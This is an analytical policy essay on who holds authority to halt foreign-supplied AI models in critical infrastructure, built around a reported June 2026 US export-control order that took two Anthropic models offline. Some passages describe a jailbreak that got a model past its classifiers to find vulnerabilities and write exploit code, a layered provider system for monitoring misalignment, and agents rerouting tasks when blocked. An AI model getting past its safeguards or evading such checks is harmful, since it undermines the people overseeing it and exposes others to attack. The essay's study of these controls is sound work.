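# Who should have authority to halt a foreign-provided AI model that runs critical infrastructure

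## What it takes to halt a foreign-provided model, and who is able to

Many countries rely on artificial intelligence models from foreign companies to help run their electricity, health care, banking and cyber defence. The company that develops such a model, or sells it as a service, is the provider. The government whose law binds the provider is its home government, usually the United States or China. The country that relies on the model is the dependent country, and the grid company, hospital or bank that uses it is the operator. All four have some way of stopping the model and a claim to decide when to do so. The dispute was largely theoretical until June 2026, when Anthropic, under a US government order, took two of its most capable models offline worldwide.

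A halt is any act that slows, stops or withdraws a running model, or blocks users' access to it. A cutoff is a halt that the provider or its home government imposes from outside the dependent country, whatever the reason. If a grid company switches off its own AI assistant, that is a halt but not a cutoff.

### What AI models do in infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose disruption would significantly affect public safety, economic stability, national security or essential services. *SoK*, a survey from Australia's national science agency (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), lists energy, water, transport, communications, health care and finance as representative sectors. Operators in these sectors have used statistical forecasting and machine learning for years. General-purpose language models, which a few foreign companies supply to everyone else, are newer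 there and mostly do different jobs.

The best guide to where different kinds of AI are used in infrastructure is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA, the US cyber agency, wrote with counterparts in six other countries. The agencies sort AI uses by distance from the machinery. Small predictive models run close to it and check sensor data for early signs of failure. Language models typically run further away, in business networks, sometimes on data that staff have exported from the control network.

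Most reported uses of AI are advice to staff or office work. American utilities use it to inspect facilities, model outages and serve customers (King, 2026, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*), and to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance (Wilden, 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*). Regulators are still finding out how extensively utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to file an inventory of every AI system in their operations (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). All of this evidence is American, so it shows what the tools do, but not how many operators abroad depend on foreign tools.

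The most capable models matter most in cyber defence, because they can find software flaws before an attacker does. The legal scholar Oren Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that Anthropic released its Mythos 5 model only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Woodward and Rogoyski argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that access to such models is becoming part of national cyber defence. They call the resulting exposure prospective for now, because basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions.

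There is little evidence that large models control equipment directly. Some modern industrial controllers do run AI, according to CISA and its partners, but these are lightweight, pre-trained predictive models that sit on the controller and handle tasks such as balancing loads. The closest evidence for language models comes from heating and cooling in buildings. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review, rates direct control by a language model as research only, tested in simulations but not validated for safety. The review includes a trial of a related design in a real office, with energy savings of 47.9 per cent over about seven and a half weeks, but overheating an office is much less serious than a failure at a substation. The US Energy Department is funding AI tools to support grid operators in real time, as Larson reported in *AI Is Usually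 Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026), so the evidence may change.

For now, halting a model mostly removes advice or a defensive tool, and the turbines keep running. But the distinction between advice and control is less clear than it looks. Thapa and colleagues describe a tired, rushed control-room worker who accepts an AI assistant's unsafe switching suggestion because it looks like standard procedure. The wrong switch opens even though the assistant has no control over the equipment.

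### One grid company, link by link

In their scenario, a transmission company in a country with no leading AI developer of its own has bought an assistant that consults engineering manuals, incident tickets and notes on the grid's layout, and helps staff sort incidents and plan maintenance. If the assistant sends every question to a hosted model, which runs on the provider's or a cloud company's servers and answers over a network, two pieces of software are involved. The model produces text. The assistant itself is an ordinary program that sends the model questions and carries out any action the text requests. Perez stresses this division because stopping either piece leaves the other running.

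At the far end of the chain, the provider holds the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and can stop the model from answering. This can happen quickly, as in June 2026, when Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to do it. Everyone else who uses that model, from hospitals to students, loses it at the same moment, and instructions the model has already issued may still go through.

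The model's weights may run on servers that belong to a cloud company rather than the provider. American cloud firms hold most of the controls that worry foreign governments: accounts, updates, encryption and infrastructure, as Chavez sets out in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (2026). A cloud company can shut down its servers about as quickly as the provider can halt the model, but doing so also stops whatever else those servers were running. If the grid company keeps its email or its public outage map with the same firm, a broad suspension could take those down too.

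A foreign provider can stop a model most precisely by cutting off a customer's account. The assistant sends a credential, a digital key, with each request, and once the provider revokes it, the next request fails. If the account belongs to the grid company alone, no other customer loses service. But many firms buy AI through a software vendor, and if the vendor uses one account for all its clients, they all lose the model at once.

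The next link is the network connection, the first one within the dependent country's reach. The company's technicians can block the traffic in minutes. Where the law allows, a government could tell telecoms carriers to do the same, but this would take longer and might disrupt other services on the same route. Blocking one path may also not be enough. Perez warns that a program that loses access to one tool may retry, switch to another or send the task through a different channel.

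The operator is the last link in the chain. Control-room staff can close the assistant, or an administrator can revoke its access to company systems, immediately and without asking anyone abroad. Only the operator's assistant stops, and the model keeps running for its other users worldwide. But managers cannot switch off an assistant they don't know about, such as one that staff adopted without approval, which Thapa and colleagues call shadow AI. Stopping the assistant at any link also doesn't undo what it has already done, such as sending messages or changing records.

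The further from the control room a halt is made, the more it usually shuts down besides its intended target. The operator can always stop its own use of the model, but it cannot keep the model running once someone upstream has stopped it. Much of the argument about who should have authority to halt is therefore about who may prevent, delay or soften a halt by someone else.

### Models on local servers, and open-weight models

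The chain is shorter when the model runs on the operator's own machines. Fu and Gabriel (2026), in *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, describe an assistant that their employer, the turbine maker GE Vernova, has installed at two gas power plants. Rules for plant control networks commonly forbid sending live data over the public internet, which rules out hosted models, so the language model runs on a server at the site. It interprets engineers' questions about why a turbine shut down and explains the answers. Fixed software retrieves the information from a map of the plant's control logic, which has about 221,000 nodes at one site. The link to the plant's systems is read-only.

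Nobody abroad can revoke a credential for a machine with no outside connection. The supplier can still withhold updates and support, but this would take months to have an effect, as the control logic changes and the unmaintained assistant slowly falls out of date. Even a sudden loss would be bearable here. The fallback, the manual procedure or substitute system that keeps a service going without the model, is the old method of having a senior engineer trace the fault through block diagrams, which can take hours. Running the model without an outside connection does limit what it can do. Fu and Gabriel had to cut back its role to fit it on a single local server.

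Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced one called Kimi K3 in July 2026. The developer cannot shut down a copy that someone else has downloaded. California's legislature recognised this in S.B. 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill's "full shutdown" covered only copies under the developer's control. The operator can still stop the model, and so can whoever controls its servers, chips or electricity.

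A model of Kimi K3's size needs a great deal of specialised hardware, and a grid company that lacks it will rent. If the company rents from a foreign cloud firm, it has most of the exposure to a foreign shutdown that it would have with a hosted model, even though the model is open-weight. Controlling the supply of chips gives less power to halt a model than controlling the servers it runs on. As Perez points out, export controls restrict who may acquire processors but do not affect processors already running, although some researchers have proposed chips that would need a licence key at intervals to keep working.

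### Forms and sources of a halt

A halt need not be total. In rising order of severity, the main forms are:

- Slowing the service, so that users get fewer or later answers. Chavez recommends throttling as a step to try before any full cutoff of an ally.
- Restricting users or functions. A provider can bar a nationality or a named customer, or block one kind of request. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public with filters that passed questions on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.
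- Suspension, in which the service stops but everyone expects it may return.
- Full withdrawal, in which the provider takes the model off the market or ends the service for good.

The provider can start any of these on its own. SpaceX, which owned the Starlink satellite service and set its terms, limited Ukraine's use of it without any US order. A provider may act because it has found a fault, because a customer has broken its rules, or for commercial reasons, and operators in the control room may be unable to tell which.

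Sanctions and export controls are the second source. Both make continued service illegal, so the government does not need access to the provider's servers. Chavez explains the American versions. Under sanctions law, chiefly the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the Treasury Department names a person or body, and American firms can no longer legally do business with them. The provider has to find that customer and close the account. Under the Export Control Reform Act, the Commerce Department can bar the supply of a technology to listed parties, or by destination, end use or category of user, including nationality. The provider must then work out which of its users the rule covers. If it cannot tell them apart, it can comply only by also cutting off users the rule was not meant to cover, which is how an order about foreign nationals cut off Americans' access to Anthropic's models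 too.

Sanctions usually block the customer's account, while export controls can restrict the model itself. A contract protects against neither, because the government's order overrides it. The government can also license service to continue, as Washington did when it allowed Huawei to keep existing networks running, but under current rules it may revoke a licence without notice. Woodward and Rogoyski say that China, as well as the United States, has the power to decide who abroad may use frontier models, though the American mechanisms are better documented.

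The third source is a direct shutdown order, issued under a government power specific to AI. Few governments have such a power. Perez examined forty AI-governance instruments, including laws, standards and company policies, and found binding stop provisions of any kind in seven. The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that refuses up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. In South Korea the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. Vietnamese agencies can require a temporary suspension after a serious incident, and Chinese regulators can order a service suspended if the provider refuses to correct violations. The United States has no equivalent power, but the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill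 before the House since July 2026, would give one to the Secretary of Homeland Security.

Several of these powers belong to countries that import most of their frontier models. Such a country can use them to order a foreign model removed from its market or its own systems. None of them requires a foreign provider to keep a service running.

### Perez's four questions

Perez argues that the phrase "kill switch" makes stopping a model sound like an engineering problem, when most of what can go wrong lies in the rules around the switch. Four questions bring out those rules: what can technically be stopped, who may stop it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. All four are hard to answer for the grid company's hosted model, though they are easy for an escalator, where there is a red button, anyone may press it, the hazard is visible, and recognising it takes no expertise.

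What can technically be stopped depends on the link described above and on what the stop might damage. In a chemical plant, an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained staff shut the process down in a set order.

The law sometimes gives authority to stop a model to a different company from the one that has the practical ability to do so. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system takes over the provider's legal duties. If the grid company's assistant were classed as high-risk, the vendor whose name is on it would have the duty to act. The foreign firm that runs the underlying model could still stop it, but would owe the vendor little more than information, cooperation and reasonable technical access.

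Perez also looked for this gap in practice, using two language models from rival companies to code some 1,400 reported cases of AI harm. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 cases kept for analysis, nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal authority for informational and economic harms, and mostly the technical means for physical harms and for AI agents that act on their own. These are publicly reported incidents from many areas of life, so they are weak evidence about power grids in particular, but they suggest that granting legal authority will achieve less as models move from giving advice to taking action.

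The third question is what evidence or event is enough to justify a halt. South Korea's law sets the threshold at imminent harm to life or body. The European duty on an operator to suspend a high-risk system begins much earlier, when the operator has "reason to consider" that the system presents a risk, and leaves that judgement to the operator. Operators need records to judge this well, but one expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or done, or why.

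Whose knowledge counts is the hardest of the four questions when the provider and the operator are in different countries. The provider knows the model's flaws and can see misuse across all its customers. Its home government may hold intelligence that it will not share. Only the grid company knows what its control room would lose if the assistant stopped working at six on a winter evening, and the decision to cut off access may be made before anyone asks the company.

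## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

On the evening of 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner, anywhere, could use its two newest models. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone within hours. More than a hundred American organisations got one of them back after two weeks, and the general public got the other back after nearly three weeks. The US government had never before used export controls to take a commercial AI product, rather than hardware, off the market, as The Next Web noted in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

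### The release and the reported flaw

Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days earlier, on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to cyber-defenders through the company's Project Glasswing. The public Fable 5 has classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic tuned these to block many harmless requests as well, which left a margin for error.

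Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak, a technique that gets past such safeguards. It led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concern to the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

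Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and Anthropic had sued. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary way for developers to cooperate with the government on new model releases, as the law firm Mayer Brown recounts in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued a mandatory order.

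### The letter of 12 June

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick addressed it to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to export either model to "any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times reprinted as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

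The order was formally a licence requirement, and Lutnick set out how to apply, but in practice it worked as a shutdown order. It took effect immediately on a service that was already running, so any answer that reached a foreign user before a licence was granted could have been an offence.

"Foreign person" meant everyone except US citizens and lawful residents, plus any organisation incorporated outside the country. Blocking traffic from abroad would not have been enough, because Anthropic would also have had to identify foreign nationals among its users in the United States and its own staff. It said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Checking passports at login would still have missed many foreign users. As a legal note on Mondaq pointed out, customers build models into their own internal tools and automated agents, so a customer's foreign employee can use the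 model without logging in to Anthropic's site.

Sources differ on whether the letter became public. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, says that Bloomberg published it on 16 June. But Bloomberg's report quotes from "a copy seen by Bloomberg News", and the legal researcher Charlie Bullock, who had read the letter, wrote the same day that it was not yet public (Bullock, 2026, *BIS’s legal theory for ordering Anthropic to shut down Fable access*). Two days later, members of Congress were still working out what it said from press accounts and conversations with experts. Several lawyers have described the letter's main terms in the same way, so those are not in doubt.

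### Two accounts of the trigger

The government said little in public about its reasons. The fullest account of its side comes from David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, as summarized in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026). According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government demonstrated a way past Fable 5's safeguards, which he described as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". He says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls when Anthropic refused. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily.

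Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its statement on the night of the order. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the faults. According to Anthropic, the faults it found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The company also said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities at once. It argued that if narrow flaws justified a recall, no company could release a frontier model, because every safeguard in the industry has such flaws.

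On 30 June, Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same vulnerabilities in its tests. Every model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If those results are right, an attacker could have got the same help from other models when Fable 5 was switched off.

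Anthropic and the government agree that the jailbreak was real but disagree about how serious it was. Anthropic has given more specific evidence, naming models and results that other researchers can check, while the government has published nothing comparable. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the flaw down. Its first statement mentioned only the finding of vulnerabilities, and it did not mention the attack code until eighteen days later. Anthropic also reports that testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong. That judgement would be awkward for the department, which issued the order, but it comes to us through Anthropic.

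There is less evidence on whether Anthropic refused a request to fix or withdraw the model. Neither of its two statements mentions such a request. Four House members, two from each party, raised the issue with Lutnick on 18 June in a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked when the department first raised its concern, whether it gave Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem, and whether it had tested rival models against the same standard. They also asked what would justify lifting the order and who would decide.

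Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to stop an unsafe model. Amodei had argued for such a power, based on third-party assessment, in an essay published days before the letter arrived. The company objected that Commerce had acted without a statutory process or published technical findings.

### How service came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and talks continued daily. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, this time to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for some users. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to the "trusted partners" listed in an annex to the letter, or to their foreign employees, and its own foreign staff could use the model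 again. The annex listed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Anthropic said it was supplying organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

Fable 5 stayed offline. The same day, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models at the government's request only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. An informal request thus led to much the same restriction at OpenAI as a formal letter had at Anthropic.

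Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products worldwide on 1 July, and the company promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as it could. Customers who used the model through a cloud company therefore had to wait longer than those who bought it directly.

The department acted after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Users pay for this with more false alarms during ordinary coding. The company listed four undertakings, some of which extend work it was already doing:

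- Government testers get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before broad release.
- Anthropic tells the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and shares its threat reports before publishing them.
- It provides staff and computing power for joint research on AI security.
- It works with the government and other companies towards a voluntary security standard for the industry.

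It is unclear how binding these commitments are. Lutnick's letter of 26 June noted, without elaborating, that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Almost all of the commitments are to the US government, and none gives an allied government advance warning of another cutoff or a say in one.

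### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Lutnick's order depended on a chain of legal claims. The weakest is the last one, that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it.

The order came in an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US controls on civilian technology that also has military uses. Such a letter privately tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence, avoiding the public notice and comment that new rules usually go through. BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, and they often precede a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. However, no earlier order had covered every foreigner in the world.

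One of the two provisions Lutnick cited, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern some factual basis, but they find no precedent for using a country-specific provision to bar all foreign nationals, including Canadians and Britons. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Lutnick did not say which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

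The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The four House members read the Act as requiring an interagency and public notice process before such controls, and asked whether Commerce had gone through it.

The model also has to be something that export law controls. The weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself. A Biden-era rule of January 2025 controlled weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it. Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves, which no earlier control had done. The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and Mayer Brown points out that the letter never identified that item.

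The remaining question is whether giving someone access to a model counts as an export. For a user abroad, an export would ordinarily mean sending the model out of the country, but a hosted model's weights stay on the server and only the text of the answer crosses the border. For a foreign national inside the United States, the government has to rely on the "deemed exports" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the country as an export to that person's home country. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the weights probably does receive a release, but someone who types a question and reads the reply never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code.

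BIS's past statements count against the order on this point. It explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and all three were still on the BIS website at the end of June.

The government could answer that access can amount to a transfer because of distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing distillation to the reverse engineering of ordinary software. A skilled engineer can, with much effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes that version.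 If the possibility of reconstruction does not make a finished program a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat with a model one.

Rozenshtein suggests a different argument, that some individual answers, such as instructions that would help an attacker, might themselves be controlled technology. Those answers clearly do reach the user. But Lutnick restricted the models rather than particular answers. To justify banning all use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to block the dangerous answers, which again depends on the disputed flaw.

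Sanctions law might have offered another basis for the order. The Treasury already uses the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But the act also protects the free flow of "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

Most published legal commentary doubts the government's position on access, but a court might still have upheld the order. Judges give the executive much leeway on national security, as Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cautions. In March, legal commentators predicted that the Pentagon's supply-chain label would quickly fail in court, but it was still in force in June.

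### The dropped lawsuit and the Remote Access Security Act

A court nearly had to rule on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Its product depended on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows, as MLex reported in *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It asked the judge to set the order aside and said it would also seek a temporary block.

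Legion dropped *Legion Legaltech v. United States* once access returned, so no judge has ruled on the merits of the government's legal theory, and the government can use it again. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to her firm Spencer Fane in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

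Congress may settle part of the question. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, would amend the 2018 Act to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as well as exports of them (CM Trade Law, 2026). Its main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting time on advanced chips that they are barred from buying. Critics of the June order cite the bill as evidence against it, arguing that Congress would hardly need to grant a power BIS already had. When the Senate sponsors introduced their version in December 2025, they also said that the existing Act does not explicitly address remote access (Sen. McCormick's office, 2025). The critics' inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislatures also pass laws to confirm powers that are in doubt.

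The two versions would affect a dependent country differently. The House bill covers any foreign person who reaches a controlled item over a network, which could include a hospital in Canada. The Senate bill covers only persons from countries such as China, and only rented cloud infrastructure, according to a summary on Congress Docket. The Senate bill would therefore give BIS no new power to issue an order like the one in June against allies. Under either version, someone would still have to show that the model itself is a controlled item.

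At the end of July the bill was awaiting a Senate vote, and its supporters could still attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). Commerce has since acted on chips, issuing an interim rule in November to restrict China's remote access to advanced computing (Kurland, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, 2026). The rule is not aimed at a foreign bank that only queries an American model, but BIS is now regulating a kind of remote access that its old advisory opinions had seemed to leave unregulated.

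### What foreign users and infrastructure lost

Fable 5's public users, whom Anthropic put in the hundreds of millions, lost a general-purpose assistant. Foreign cyber-defenders lost more, because allied governments had been using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall*. Axios reported that the loss stunted their cyber capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, was evaluating the two models when they went offline. It had earlier helped to probe Fable 5's safeguards, so the order cut off one of the bodies best placed to judge how serious the flaw was.

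The amount of defensive work that stopped is harder to establish. Mythos 5 was three days old, and Anthropic had given selected users an earlier version of Mythos months before. The company said the order left all its other models available. Allied governments may therefore have continued some of their "Mythos" work on the earlier version, and no public account separates work done on the two versions.

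American defenders regained access to Mythos 5 first. On 30 June, four days after Lutnick cleared the first American partners, Anthropic was still discussing with the government when its international partners could have access again. The next day it announced that access to both models was restored, but didn't say when each foreign partner had regained it. So a foreign employee of a listed American company could use the model before an allied government's cyber agency could.

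A week before the order, a presidential memorandum on AI and national security told US agencies to ensure that no company or adversary could disable, without the government's knowledge and approval, an AI system that their missions depend on. Allied governments had no such protection against a US order that disabled AI systems they depended on.

Nobody has publicly reported a power cut, a closed hospital or a failed payment system as a result of the order. This is only partly reassuring, because no operator could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, and anyone who had started using it could go back to the model they had used the week before. An operator that had relied on one model for years and let its older procedures lapse would find losing it much harder to cope with. Harm to cyber defence is also easy to miss. A vulnerability that a defender failed to find during those weeks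 might lead to a break-in months later that nobody connects with the missing tool.

The order showed how little say a dependent country has once its supplier's government acts. A dispute between American officials and an American company was enough to cut off foreign users, whether or not their own governments were in dispute with Washington. Applying for a licence and negotiating the terms of return fell to Anthropic, and the customer that went to court was also American. A foreign grid company that needed either model could only wait for the outcome of the talks.

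## The case for leaving the decision to the provider

In June, Anthropic carried out a halt that it had argued against. One view is that the decision should have been Anthropic's, because the company that builds and runs a model knows the most about it. Hardly anyone defends this as a complete answer, and Anthropic itself, in its safety policy, favours having third parties judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough. But the case is worth setting out in full because most customers have already agreed to the provider's discretion in their contracts.

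### What a provider can see and do

A provider handles requests from all its customers, so it can notice an attack on its safeguards that any single operator would see at most once. It can also put probes inside the model, which a grid company that sends questions to a hosted model cannot do. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring the company's internal use of its models. Probes read the model's internal activity, a second model reviews its behaviour, an AI agent investigates anything suspicious, and people respond.

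The provider can also act quickly, as the June shutdown showed. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, 2026), although that figure is for research work, not the service customers use.

A provider can also keep a halt far narrower than the June order by closing one account, refusing one kind of request or sending such requests to a weaker model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's internal safety advisers try to recommend measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

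Finally, the provider's name is on the product, and the provider loses customers if the product does harm or repeatedly becomes unavailable. Companies do sometimes act on this incentive. Perez found 241 incidents in which somebody had stopped a harmful AI system. Private firms made the decision in 76 of them, more than the 58 ordered by agencies or the 41 ordered by courts. Microsoft, for example, took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 after it began posting racist messages.

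### What the contracts reserve

Anthropic's standard terms allow it to suspend some or all of a customer's access if the law forbids the service, or if supplying that customer "would result in a material increase in the cost of providing the Services". Anthropic also accepts "no liability" for resulting losses, including lost data and profits. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a law firm's guide for British businesses, includes both clauses and says that most AI and technology contracts let the supplier suspend an unlawful service, usually without liability.

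The legality clause changes little, since a government order overrides the contract anyway. The cost clause is more troubling for a hospital or a grid company. Read literally, it lets Anthropic suspend a customer even when nothing is wrong with the model and nobody has misused it. The exclusion of liability also weakens the claim that the provider answers for its product, because the customer bears the losses from an interruption, though Anthropic may lose the customer.

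### What the safety frameworks commit providers to

Leading developers also publish safety frameworks, which explain how they test for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find them. Twelve companies did so after a summit in Seoul in 2024, and new laws increasingly rely on these documents to hold developers to account, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note. Perez found that the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cover whether to develop or release a model but do not provide for stopping one already in use. Microsoft's more general standard from 2022 goes a little further by requiring its developers to describe how to turn features off and how long the change takes to reach every user. They may also discontinue a system that proves unfit for its purpose.

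Perez read Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. In it, Anthropic promises a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including all those in public use. Its chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision on deployment. The company commits to delaying development and deployment only in certain situations that depend on what its competitors are doing. Otherwise it says it "would strongly consider" a pause. Under the stricter first version, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It has since given up much of that duty, though in April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit (Anthropic, 2026).

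OpenAI says in its Preparedness Framework that if it finds evidence that its safeguards are failing, it will check the evidence and review the safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting that framework in August 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which Perez did not review, comes closer to covering a model in use. In it, OpenAI promises to monitor models after release and to have response teams "mitigate and contain incidents". Those teams' work could include taking a model offline, but the passage on incidents doesn't mention withdrawing a model or warning customers.

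The firmest promise is in the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. A company that signs it agrees to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if it cannot find the model's systemic risks acceptable. But as Perez points out, the company itself decides what is acceptable. The promise is also meant to protect people from a dangerous model, not an operator that has come to rely on it. S.B. 1047, which California's governor vetoed, was unusual in addressing both concerns. It would have required a developer to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

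### Three restrictions that companies chose

SpaceX made this kind of decision during a war when it limited Ukraine's use of Starlink, although Starlink is a satellite network and not an AI model. In September 2022 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, refused an urgent Ukrainian request to switch on coverage near Crimea for a sea-drone attack on the Russian fleet. He later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major escalation. According to Walter Isaacson's biography of him, Musk had spoken to a Russian ambassador who warned of a nuclear response, and a Ukrainian minister pleaded with Musk by text message. Ukraine had no formal way to appeal. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had also taken steps to stop Ukrainian forces from controlling drones through Starlink, because it had never intended the service as a weapon.

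Chavez uses Starlink as an example of a provider acting without a government order. The example is right about the drones but less clear for Crimea, because Musk also said that US sanctions barred him from switching on coverage there without government approval. Microsoft's role in the loss of email at the International Criminal Court is similarly unclear.

Microsoft's decision about an Israeli military unit was narrower and better documented. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, which gathers intelligence, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review with an outside law firm. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, because it does not supply technology for mass surveillance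 of civilians. Microsoft told the ministry beforehand and left its other services running, including cybersecurity. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data elsewhere within days of the first article, so the halt may have done little to stop the surveillance. Microsoft did not announce an independent body the ministry could appeal to.

The third restriction did not depend on any customer's conduct. On 5 September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in countries where it does not offer its products, such as China. The rule applies wherever the company operates. Anthropic said that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help intelligence services, and that they could use its models to build competing ones or to serve China's military. Its announcement mentioned no transition period or appeal.

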